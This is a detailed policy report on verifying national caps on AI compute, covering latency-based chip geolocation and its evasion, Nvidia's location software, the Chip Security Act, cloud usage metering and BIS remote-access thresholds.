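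One proposal is to identify a chip by small manufacturing differences. A program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one chip to another. The regulator would record each chip's results before its sale and later ask for some of those results again. In a test on 24 rented H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from two runs.

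A serious weakness of this approach for locating chips is that an owner could speed up the computation to mask a longer network delay. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel recognise that optimisation or overclocking could give an owner room to move the chip. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature. At present, their method looks more useful for an on-site inspector checking whether a machine is the right one.

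Key extraction is a less serious problem for share caps than for smuggling, because the caps apply to large companies with a lot to lose. IAPS puts US technology companies in its least hostile category of owners, who spend little on attacks and strongly want to avoid discovery. A cloud provider that extracted keys from hundreds of chips would need many engineers to keep quiet, and the evidence would point to fraud rather than a bookkeeping error. Still, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expects that determined governments could get around chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress, and notes that many verification technologies have not yet been seriously stress-tested.

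The regulator also has to know where its own servers are and keep control of them. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted a target's apparent location by about 700 km. The servers' recorded locations can also be wrong without any attack. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026), which tests claims about where computers on the internet are, allows a margin of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about the position of its own measuring points. That margin makes little difference when distinguishing Tokyo from Shanghai, but it can cover a whole country the size of Singapore.

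The servers would not cost much. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen would be enough to detect smuggling, and that a scheme could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, also published by IAPS, estimate a higher $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus under $1 million to develop the chip software. Even that is small compared with the roughly $300 million that 10,000 H100s cost at $30,000 each. A share cap would probably need more servers than smuggling controls do, because the regulator would have to tell many legal destinations apart from one another.

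### How accurate the trials have been

Before the present concern with AI chips, researchers in the 2010s developed many delay checks to find out whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the country named in the contract. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) adapted the idea to check internet users' locations for purposes such as online gambling and media licensing. Attacks appeared just as early. IAPS reports a 2010 experiment in which a target added delays to shift its apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

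Later work located ordinary computers more accurately. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 servers, and similar results in the United States with 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where servers were plentiful and well placed.

The best of these figures are hard to apply to a firm that wants to cheat, because they depend on calibration. The servers first exchange signals to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time on ordinary internet routes, which is much less than the physical limit. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* mentions a rule of thumb of about 67 km per millisecond of round trip, which holds for all but 0.04% of measured paths. A firm that leases its own fibre can avoid the detours and queues built into the calibration, making a chip look closer than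 it is. Private fibre cannot beat the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond of round trip, so using that limit gives a larger circle but much stronger evidence.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented AI chips, without help from the chipmaker or the cloud provider. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For a B200, 168 devices gave usable timings. The nearest got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that device. Combining the measurements placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. They discarded one other device because its timing was physically impossible for its registered location, so that location had to be wrong. For an older V100, in an area with fewer devices, the result was within 270 km.

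An earlier attempt with 30 servers did much worse. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test accepted both Reykjavik and the machine's claimed location, Sofia.

The B200 result is encouraging, but it involved a provider with no known reason to cheat. The devices timed a reply from the machine's network port, while a separate program identified the chip. Another computer answering at the same network address could have produced the same timings while the B200 was somewhere else. A secure version would need the chip itself to sign the timed reply. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype of such a system for the H100.

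### Singapore and Johor

For controls on smuggling to China, an error of 100 km is often acceptable, because a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, for example, has travelled about 2,500 km. But two countries with separate 7% caps can be much closer together. Johor, where companies have built many of Malaysia's large data centres, is separated from Singapore by a strait about a kilometre wide at the road crossing, and light in fibre covers that distance and back in a hundredth of a millisecond.

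A server in central Singapore, 15 km from the Malaysian shore, would have to receive a reply within 0.15 milliseconds to prove that a chip was in Singapore. Every tenth of a millisecond that the chip, the processor and the network switches take adds 10 km to the circle's radius, unless the regulator knows exactly how much delay to subtract. The 79 km circle from the B200 trial, drawn around the same server, would contain all of Singapore and much of southern Johor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but "relatively low precision", which fits the Singapore case.

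Suppose a firm has 1,000 million TPP worldwide. Delay checks confirm that 60 million of this is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. The firm reports another 15 million in Singapore, but the reply times fit Johor, in Malaysia, equally well. Malaysia's share is therefore between 6% and 7.5%, so the regulator cannot tell whether the firm is within the 7% cap.

This problem doesn't arise under some other caps. Singapore and Malaysia were both outside the allied group in the January 2025 rule, so those 15 million TPP would have counted towards the 25% cap in either place. They also count as foreign in either place under the majority test. The difficult borders for that test are those of the United States. Montreal is about 60 km from New York State, so a nearby server might not be able to show which side of the border a chip was on. Most of Virginia and Texas is far enough from a foreign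 border that a reply within a millisecond or two would show that a chip was in the United States.

Where the border is too close, the regulator can put a trusted server inside the data centre. A chip that responds to it in 0.1 milliseconds is within 10 km of the building. This would leave some doubt about sites right beside the strait but would rule out one 40 km into Johor. An inspector would have to confirm the address, install the server and seal it, because a firm that could secretly move it would control the result. *Location Verification for AI Chips* also suggests fitting sites near borders with antennas for authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary ones.

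A data centre does not move, so one visit is enough to establish which country it is in. After that, the regulator only has to confirm from time to time that the chips are still there. Network delay checks from nearby servers can show whether a chip has been moved far. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes network checks in general as a complement to other methods and "not sufficient on their own".

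### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built a version of the delay check. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, which summarises a Reuters report, the software uses the security features of Nvidia's chips and estimates a chip's rough location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Wccftech that the software helps indicate which country a chip is in, and that the company had demonstrated the technology privately before starting to offer it to customers.

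The software belongs to a monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and now calls Fleet Intelligence. The service is mainly meant to help operators keep their chips running by tracking temperature, power use, faults and performance. Customers who opt in install a small program that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud. According to TechSpot, the data include the GPUs' physical location. Nvidia says the service can also check a fleet's inventory and whether anyone has altered the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them.

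The service is free and generally available, according to daily.dev, but its cryptographic integrity checks support only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Converge Digest reports that the program only reads data, that Nvidia has published its code, and that the cloud company Lambda uses it on both Blackwell and Hopper chips. Lambda's published comments are about detecting failures. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers use the location feature or how often it gets the country wrong.

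The biggest limitation for checking a share cap is that the customer decides which machines to enrol. A firm could install the program on its machines at home and in Norway but not in Malaysia, and its dashboard would show nothing wrong. A regulator would need a rule that every covered chip must take part, and would have to get the results from Nvidia or from its own servers, not from the firm's dashboard. It would also be relying on Nvidia's accuracy, even though Nvidia's largest customers are the firms under inspection.

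### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks of some kind. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that negotiators agreed to put into the annual defence bill, would make exported AI chips subject to a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this does not have to be a feature of the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable kinds:

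- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries that all the chips are accounted for, if the Commerce Department finds that they keep continuous and secure control of them;
- delay checks through a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the department approves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this version also offers about four options, any one of which is enough, and lets Commerce choose. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a firm would have time to prepare. The requirement would take effect up to a year after the Act became law, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

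Either version would be of limited help with a share cap. The August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, calls for a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". A system could meet that standard by ruling out China, even if it couldn't tell Singapore from Malaysia. The Act also covers only exported chips, so a firm's domestic chips, which make up at least half the total under the majority test, would need no mechanism. An American cloud company that satisfied the Act by certifying its own foreign chips would give the regulator no independent evidence.

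One optional clause could be more useful. According to Rehman, the March text would let Commerce record where each advanced chip goes after export and who uses it there. If Commerce did so, it could compare its list of exported chips with a firm's own list.

Other parts of the bill have become weaker as it has moved through Congress. The March text required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached unauthorized users. A June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) says only that the rule "may include" one.

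As of 8 December 2026, the Act is in the House's defence bill but is not yet law. AIAIAI.FYI and Shepardson and Freifeld describe the bill but do not say which mechanisms would comply with the final text.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposes the Act. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It has also argued that Congress would damage trust in American chips by rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that required location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips.

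Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says that Nvidia representatives privately told him chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled the representatives' reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the requirement, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

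Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia sells software that estimates which country a chip is in, so it is unlikely to consider the task impossible. The Act's list makes the trade group's claim of "infeasible" even harder to defend, because a company could comply through audits that need no new technology. The group's claim of "untested" is better supported. The public trials are small, the cryptographic version for the H100 is a rudimentary prototype, and nobody has published a test in which an owner with physical access to the chips tried hard to defeat the system. For the 7% caps, someone would also have to run that test across a border like the one between Singapore and Johor.

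## Metering and dividing shared cloud capacity

Location checks can establish which country a chip is in, but not whose work it is doing. That doesn't matter if a share cap counts chips by owner. If it counts them by use, the regulator has to work out how many chips each cloud customer is using, even though customers may share servers or individual chips. Under the November 2026 rule, some data centres already need to do a similar calculation for their Chinese customers.

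The calculation starts with metering, which means recording how much of which hardware was reserved or used, by whom and when. Cloud providers do this to bill customers and keep their machines running, so a regulator has to convert the records before using them to calculate a share.

### From a chip to a bill

Each step in renting cloud capacity leaves a record. Suppose a customer rents eight H100 chips in Virginia for a day. The customer orders a type of machine, and the provider's control software finds a free server of that type in one of the data centre's clusters, which are groups of servers joined by a fast network. The software then starts a virtual machine, a software environment that works like a separate computer, on that server. A program called a scheduler may then assign the customer's jobs to particular chips. Afterwards, the billing system multiplies the hours used by the hourly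 price.

| Level | Main record | Who could alter it | Who else may hold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Equipment list and electricity readings | Site operator | Chipmaker, electricity supplier |
| Cluster | Scheduler log of jobs, machines and times | Whoever runs the scheduler | Usually nobody |
| Server | Log of virtual machines started and stopped | Cloud provider | Customer, in its own system logs |
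| Chip | Telemetry, such as power draw and activity | Whoever administers the server | Chipmaker, if the server is enrolled in its monitoring service |
| Part of a chip | Sharing settings and program logs | Whoever administers the server | Usually nobody |
| Customer account | Invoice and detailed billing lines | Cloud provider | Customer and its auditors |

Slurm, a scheduler that many AI and research clusters use, records each job's account, machines, and start and end times, and can also record how many GPUs the job received. On a large dedicated cluster, the tenant often runs the scheduler, so the provider's logs may show only that one customer held several thousand chips for a year. That is enough to check a cap on the share of a firm's compute in a jurisdiction, because the cap does not depend on how the firm divides chips among its teams.

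Telemetry, or readings from the hardware, can confirm that a chip was working, but it is easy to misread. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's basic monitoring tool is the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a program that occupies a small part of the chip can produce a reading of 100%. The readings also don't identify the customer, so an auditor has to match the chip's identifier and the time of the reading against the log of virtual machines.

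The provider controls most of these records and could rewrite them. A bill is harder to falsify because the customer has a copy and will object to paying for machines it did not rent. But the customer mainly cares about the amount and may not dispute a wrong location. If the customer and the provider would both benefit from recording 1,000 chips in Malaysia as being in Virginia, matching copies of the bill are weak evidence of where the chips are.

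A regulator could make later changes to a provider's logs detectable by requiring the provider to send it a daily cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The logs could stay with the provider until an audit. A dishonest provider could still write false logs, but it would have to keep its scheduler, server and billing records consistent every day, before it knew which days an auditor would choose.

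### Billing lines and the FOCUS standard

A developer that rents from three cloud companies may receive three bills in different formats. The FinOps Foundation, a nonprofit trade association for people who manage cloud spending, publishes a common format called the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS). *FOCUS spec v1.3* (2025) covers, among other things, service location, usage attribution, and commitments that a customer has paid for but not fully used.

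A billing line in the FOCUS format can give the account, the service, the quantity, the period and the cloud region. *Moving from FOCUS 1.0 preview to FOCUS 1.0* explains that the region has both a code and a readable name. One of Microsoft's region codes, for example, is "brazilsouth". A regulator would need one table matching region codes to countries and another matching machine types to chips.

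Amazon's p5.48xlarge machine, for instance, contains eight H100s, or 126,656 TPP. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a customer whose monthly bill shows 3,600 hours of this machine in Virginia ran five of them on average, or 633,280 TPP. The regulator needs hourly billing lines to tell whether the customer ran five machines all month or 50 machines for three days, because the monthly total is the same in both cases.

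Version 1.3 of the FOCUS billing specification, published in December 2025, adds columns where providers can disclose how they divided the cost of a shared resource, as well as the result. Customers previously had to devise their own formulas, according to the FinOps Foundation. CIO Dive reports that the new version also adds information on how recent and complete the data are. This would help a regulator because providers often correct bills after the month ends, which could change a share calculated too early.

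FOCUS was designed to divide costs, and a customer's share of the cost can differ from its share of the chip time. Suppose two customers each use a chip for 12 hours, but one gets a 60% discount. The other pays 71% of the total for half the chip time. A regulator should therefore use the quantities on the bill and ignore the prices.

### How tenants share chips

Whole-chip rental is the easiest kind of sharing to attribute because each chip has only one customer in any given hour, and that customer is assigned the chip's full TPP. Companies that train large models usually rent this way, by the server or by the cluster. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) describes a move towards contracts that reserve GPU capacity, partly to satisfy lenders. If that continues, a fairly small number of long contracts could account for much of the world's rented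 capacity, and a regulator could use the contracts to attribute that capacity and metering to check the results.

A provider can also divide a chip into hardware partitions. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU splits an A100, an H100 or a later data-centre chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. The smallest partition of an H100 has a seventh of the processing units available for sharing, so renting it for a day would count as about 2,262 TPP.

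Some combinations of partitions leave part of a chip unused. If two customers each take three-sevenths of an H100's processing units and half its memory, nobody can use the last seventh of the processing units because no memory is left. The simplest solution is to assign that seventh to the provider. A rule should also apply its performance threshold to the whole chip before dividing it. Otherwise, a firm could rent thousands of one-seventh partitions of A100s, each with only 713 TPP, and argue that none was powerful enough to count.

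Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on the whole chip, switching so quickly that they appear to run at once. Each program's share of the chip varies with what the others are doing. Nvidia has warned in its guide to time-slicing under Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, that its standard monitoring tool cannot match readings to individual programs in this mode. Any division of usage between customers may therefore be an estimate.

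Time-slicing can also inflate a chip count. To let ten programs book the same chip, an operator can set the scheduler to list it as ten GPUs, so a server with eight chips appears to have 80. An auditor who relied on the scheduler's list would overstate the firm's capacity tenfold. Programs that share a chip this way have no separate protected memory, so operators mostly use time-slicing for small jobs within one organisation, and a regulator usually doesn't need to divide the chip's capacity between organisations.

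Interruptible capacity is spare capacity that a provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice, typically two minutes at Amazon. A dozen customers may use one chip in a day. None of them has a reservation, so a count of reserved chips leaves out their use. If the provider lends out a chip that another customer has reserved but left idle, both customers may report the same chip.

Many companies use AI without renting chips. They send text to a model that another firm runs and pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. The provider processes requests from many customers in batches, so one chip may be working for dozens of them at once. The bill shows only tokens, and the provider has to estimate how much chip time each kind of token takes.

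Suppose a service with 100 H100s processes 8 billion input tokens and produces 1 billion output tokens in a day, and each output token takes five times as much chip time as an input token. One customer sends long documents and gets short answers, using 4.5 billion of the input tokens and 0.1 billion of the output tokens. That is 51% of the tokens but 38% of the chip time, so dividing the chips by token count assigns the customer 51 of them, and dividing by chip time assigns it 38. For a share cap, it would be simpler and probably fairer to assign all 100 to the company that runs the model, because the customers have no say in where that company puts its chips.

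### Dividing one server

The choice of method matters even for a single server. For example, a server with eight H100s has 192 chip-hours of capacity over 24 hours. Tenant A reserves four chips for the whole day but uses them for only 12 hours, or 48 chip-hours. Tenant B reserves two chips and uses them all day, which is also 48 chip-hours. Tenant C has no reservation and rents the last two chips for 12 hours as interruptible capacity, using 24 chip-hours. The other 72 chip-hours are idle.

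To convert chip-hours into chips, the regulator divides by the length of the period:

chips attributed = chip-hours attributed / hours in the period

A's reservation covers 96 chip-hours, and 96 / 24 is four chips, or 63,328 TPP. Other methods give different answers.

| Method | A | B | C | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By reservation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| By use | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
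| By use, with idle time spread pro rata | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 8 |
| By reservation, then by use for unreserved chips | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The pro rata method divides the whole server among the tenants in proportion to their use. A used 48 of the 120 chip-hours that the tenants used in total, so A gets 40% of the eight chips.

Suppose A is an American developer with the same arrangement on 1,000 of these servers in Norway. It also rents 3,500 H100s in the United States and keeps them busy all day. By reservation, 4,000 of its 7,500 chips are abroad, or 53.3%, and it would fail the majority test if that test counted rented chips. By use, 2,000 of 5,500 are abroad, or 36.4%. With idle time spread pro rata, 3,200 of 6,700 are abroad, or 47.8%.

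Accountants often divide the cost of idle capacity in proportion to use, because somebody has to pay for the whole machine. This method is seriously flawed as a basis for a legal limit because one tenant's count depends on what the others do. If B cancels its contract and nobody replaces it, the remaining tenants use 72 chip-hours, of which A uses 48, or two-thirds. The method then assigns A 5.33 chips, although A has reserved only four and changed nothing.

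Attribution by use avoids that problem, but it lets a firm lower its foreign share by leaving reserved chips abroad idle. Attribution by reservation includes those chips but misses customers who rent by the hour. For a cap on the capacity a firm can call on, it seems best to assign reserved chips to whoever reserved them, unreserved chips to whoever is using them, and the rest to the provider. The total still comes to eight, so the regulator can compare it with the number of chips in the server.

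"Use" needs a definition, because a chip can be assigned to a customer but idle, or busy but running far below its maximum speed. Meta reported that its chips ran at roughly 38% to 43% of their peak arithmetic speed while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, a respectable result. At that rate, if a regulator counted the operations that chips actually performed, a training run that fully occupied 10,000 H100s would count as using about 4,000. Counting the hours a chip is assigned to a customer is simpler, and the provider already bills for those hours.

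### The remote-access threshold

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that US export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. For years, BIS therefore had little reason to ask who was using a chip remotely, and a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia.

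The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips when a company knows they will go into a data centre above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also covers customers headquartered in Macau and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. An operator passes the threshold when it supplies these customers with 758 H100s or 334 B200s.

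The name and address on a cloud bill are not enough to determine whether the customer counts. In May 2026 guidance on an earlier licence requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) applied a similar headquarters test to companies located elsewhere, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese.

The licence requirement appears to cover every controlled chip bound for the data centre, whichever customer will use it. If an operator rents 800 of the 100,000 H100s in a building to Chinese companies, its next delivery to that building would need a licence even if the new chips were for a Norwegian bank.

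The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves some doubt about whether to combine the computing power used by several customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with headquarters in a listed country, and in another to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each use 500 H100s at one site. Each uses 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million, which is over it. A cautious operator would combine their totals, because under the other reading any number of Chinese companies could each rent 757 H100s in the same building.

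The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. If a Chinese retailer uses 900 H100s and 300 of them only recommend products, excluding those 300 reduces its total from 14.2 million TPP to 9.5 million. It would be hard to confirm from metering records that the 300 chips were used only for recommendations. A scheduler log can identify a job and telemetry can show that a chip was busy, but neither reliably distinguishes a recommender system from the training of a language model. The retailer could also run both on the same chips at different hours.

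The BIS text covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which raises a similar difficulty for shared model services. A Chinese company that buys answers from a model in Malaysia benefits from the chips that run it without controlling them. If this counts as indirect access, operators will have to convert tokens into TPP, and BIS will have to specify the method.

### Which records matter before and after delivery

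A data centre that has not yet opened has no usage records. The rule depends on what an exporter knows at the time of the transaction, and in US export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A chip seller therefore has to look at the operator's contracts, business plan and customer list. If the operator has already agreed to reserve 2,000 H100s for a Chinese developer, the seller can't reasonably claim that future usage is unknown.

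Metering becomes more useful after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also applies if the access a data centre provides later rises above the threshold, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original export. An operator that rents 600 H100s to Chinese customers in January and 800 in June would need a licence by June. The original seller might never learn of the change, so the operator has to keep a running total and stop new rentals before the total passes the threshold.

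Data centres that already exceeded the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. BIS says that those that do not will "face future export restrictions". Their metering records from before November are therefore likely to be the first that BIS has strong reason to examine.

A separate part of the rule exempts American companies in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries from licensing if whoever exports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. Over time, those reports could give BIS an independent list of deliveries to compare with a firm's own count in the five countries, which could help with a share cap. The reports would not show who uses the chips, and BIS would still need to find out when chips are removed.

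### Peak or average use

Suppose Chinese customers use 900 H100s at a data centre in Malaysia for eight hours a day and 300 for the other 16. They are allowed to use up to 1,200 at once, but have never used that many.

| Measure | H100s | TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the customers may start | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Yes |
| Peak use | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Average use over the day | 500 | 7.9 million | No |

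It seems unsettled which of these figures counts. BIS writes of a "significant volume of computing power", and "volume" could suggest an amount supplied over time. Morrison Foerster write that the control applies when "access exceeds" 12,000,000 TPP, and their description of the threshold mentions no averaging period. They suggest that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

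The peak is the more natural reading, because a chip's TPP stays the same when the chip is idle. BIS also says it wants to prevent use "at a computing power level" suited to training or running advanced models. The word "access" could even support the highest figure in the table, because a customer has access to every chip it is allowed to start, but an unused limit is weak evidence of what a data centre provides.

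There is a reasonable case for using a monthly average, because the amount of computation that goes into a model depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. A customer that uses 7,500 H100s for three days does as much computing as one that uses 750 for a 30-day month, and both average 11.9 million TPP over the month, which is under the threshold. BIS has little reason to treat them differently if it cares about the total computation available for training, but the 7,500 chips are the bigger concern if it cares about access to a large cluster.

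Under a literal peak test, a scheduling error that started a 758th H100 for one minute would put an operator over the threshold. BIS could avoid this by using the highest average over any one hour. Electricity companies similarly charge large customers for their highest demand over a short interval, often 15 or 30 minutes. One hour would suit cloud providers because many can already produce hourly usage records.

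### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites. The rule therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each supply these customers with 500 H100s provide 7.9 million TPP each, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP exceeds it.

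Nearly all of a large cloud company's data centres are connected by network, so a cable between two sites is hardly enough to treat them as linked. Better evidence would be a scheduler that can send the same customer's job to either site, a common pool of reserved capacity, or software that automatically moves work when one site is full. An auditor could look for these in the network and scheduler settings and check the logs for jobs that ran across both sites.

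An auditor needs usage records on a common clock to calculate peak use across linked sites. Suppose Chinese customers use 500 H100s by day and 200 at night in Malaysia, and the same in Brazil, which is about 11 hours behind. If the busy periods never overlap, the customers never use more than 700 H100s at once, or 11.1 million TPP. Adding the two sites' separate peaks gives 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. An auditor with only the two daily maximums would therefore find a breach that the hourly records would not show.

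Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing capacity that serves these customers from the rest. Separation would make the metering easier to check, because every chip in a dedicated hall could count towards the total without the need to divide capacity by tenant. But a separate hall in the same building would still be part of the same data centre and would not by itself lower the total.

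### What a share cap based on use would need

The November threshold applies to one data centre or one linked group, but a share cap based on use would require similar records for every place where a firm rents chips, including its home country. Under an ownership rule, a cloud provider with 500,000 chips would have 500,000 inventory entries, few of which would change from day to day. Recording each chip's user every hour would produce 4.38 billion entries a year, though long reservations would let the provider condense many of them.

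The regulator would also have to make every provider use the same method to attribute chips. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s from one provider at home and uses them 60% of the time, and reserves 8,000 from another provider abroad and uses them 90% of the time. The developer's share abroad can be above or below 50%, depending on whether each provider counts all reserved chips or only the time they are in use.

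| Method at home | Method abroad | Chips at home | Chips abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Reservation | 10,000 | 8,000 | 44.4% |
| Use | Use | 6,000 | 7,200 | 54.5% |
| Reservation | Use | 10,000 | 7,200 | 41.9% |
| Use | Reservation | 6,000 | 8,000 | 57.1% |

A developer that could choose the measure would ask its home provider to report reservations and its foreign provider to report use. It would also have an incentive to omit a foreign provider from its report. The regulator could detect the omission by requiring providers to report their large customers, so that each rented chip appeared in two companies' reports with the same dates, country and customer.

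An auditor could pick chip-hours at random from the provider's records, weighted by TPP, and compare the server log, telemetry and billing line for each with the customer's own copy. By the same formula as for physical inspections, 59 such checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the provider has attributed 5% of the capacity wrongly. The auditor should also start some checks from the equipment list, because a chip left out of the provider's metering system would never appear in a sample of metered hours.

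## What customers and providers cannot see

A customer often does not know which country handled its requests, and a provider often does not know which company it is ultimately serving. Metering records supply this information only if someone recorded where the work ran and who the customer really was. If either is missing, there may be no reliable figure for checking a cap on the share of compute a firm uses in a given jurisdiction.

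### Where a request runs

A firm that rents whole machines chooses a cloud region and can test the provider's claim about their location by measuring signal delays. A firm that sends requests to a hosted AI model has less control. The provider may run copies of the model in a dozen countries and send each request to whichever site has idle chips. Customers can usually restrict this routing, but they may pay more or get less capacity.

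Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of its model-hosting service, Bedrock, keep requests within a geographic area, such as the United States or the European Union, or allow them to run in any supported commercial region worldwide. The global option costs about 10% less. For some models, customers can also pin requests to a single region. In an example from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request sent from Virginia under the American option can run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. The choice among these three doesn't affect a cap on the share of compute in a country, because all are in the United States.

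Microsoft's EU "data zone" is less precise. In May 2026 it covered nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU, and Microsoft may add others without notice. Timewell quotes newer wording from Microsoft that adds a zone for Asia Pacific. Compute in a zone that included both Japan and India would be hard to count under the January 2025 caps, under which Japan was an allied country and India had a 7% limit. The mix of countries would not matter for the majority test, because the whole zone is foreign.

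Customers cannot always tell from a cloud region's name where their requests will be processed. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* promises that a request sent to the Iowa region will stay in the United States. For a European region, it promises processing within the country for some models, but for others it promises only that processing will stay within the EU, so a request sent to Frankfurt may run outside Germany.

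What customers learn afterwards varies even more.

| Provider | Widest routing option | Location information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Any supported commercial region | The log names the region that processed each request |
| Google Cloud | Any Google Cloud location | In December 2025, Google told customers they could not know the region when making a request |
| Microsoft | Any Azure region | Its guide to the routing options describes no record for each request |
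| Anthropic | Any available location | The reply has a location field, but the only settings are "us" and "global" |

Google Cloud said that customers "can't control or know which region" receives a request sent to its global address. Anthropic routes requests globally by default, but its *Data residency* settings let customers keep processing in the United States for 1.1 times the standard price. A customer that accepts the default may not learn which country its request was processed in.

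AWS's log is the most useful of these for a regulator, but an auditor has to ask for it early. According to AWS, customers can look up the past 90 days of events by default and have to set up longer storage themselves. If a rule required reports twice a year, a firm that hadn't set up longer storage would have lost half the period's records before its report was due. The bill can't replace the log, because AWS sets the price by the region the customer sends the request from. If a company sends a request from Virginia using global routing and the work runs in Mumbai, an auditor relying on the price would place the work in Virginia.

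Suppose a developer must keep its share of compute abroad within a 50% cap. It rents 600 H100s at home and 500 abroad, and reserves globally routed capacity equivalent to another 200. Its share abroad is 38.5% if all the global capacity runs at home and 53.8% if all of it runs abroad, so without logs, nobody outside the provider can tell whether it is within the cap. If logs show that 40% of the global capacity's chip time was abroad, the share is 580 / 1,300, or 44.6%.

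Assigning the chips behind a hosted model to the company that runs the model would avoid the problem, because that company knows or can find out where the chips are. This is also the simpler option for metering.

### Police Scotland and Microsoft

British law restricts the transfer of police data overseas, so the Scottish Police Authority, which oversees Police Scotland, needed to know where Microsoft would process the data officers put into Microsoft 365, its online office software. Microsoft had already told the Authority that it could not guarantee data sovereignty for the product, according to the Authority's reply to a freedom of information request, *FOI 2024/25-006* (2024).

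The Scottish Police Authority (2025) wrote in a risk assessment that Microsoft had declined to share the "specific countries where our data may be processed". Microsoft referred the authority to a general list of subcontractors, some of them in China, and would not confirm which ones would handle Scottish data. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft refuses to divulge data flows to Police Scotland* reports that the police force asked in November 2024 for the locations of subcontractors in one part of the network, and that Microsoft refused because the information was "commercially sensitive". Microsoft told the magazine that it complies with all laws that apply to its services.

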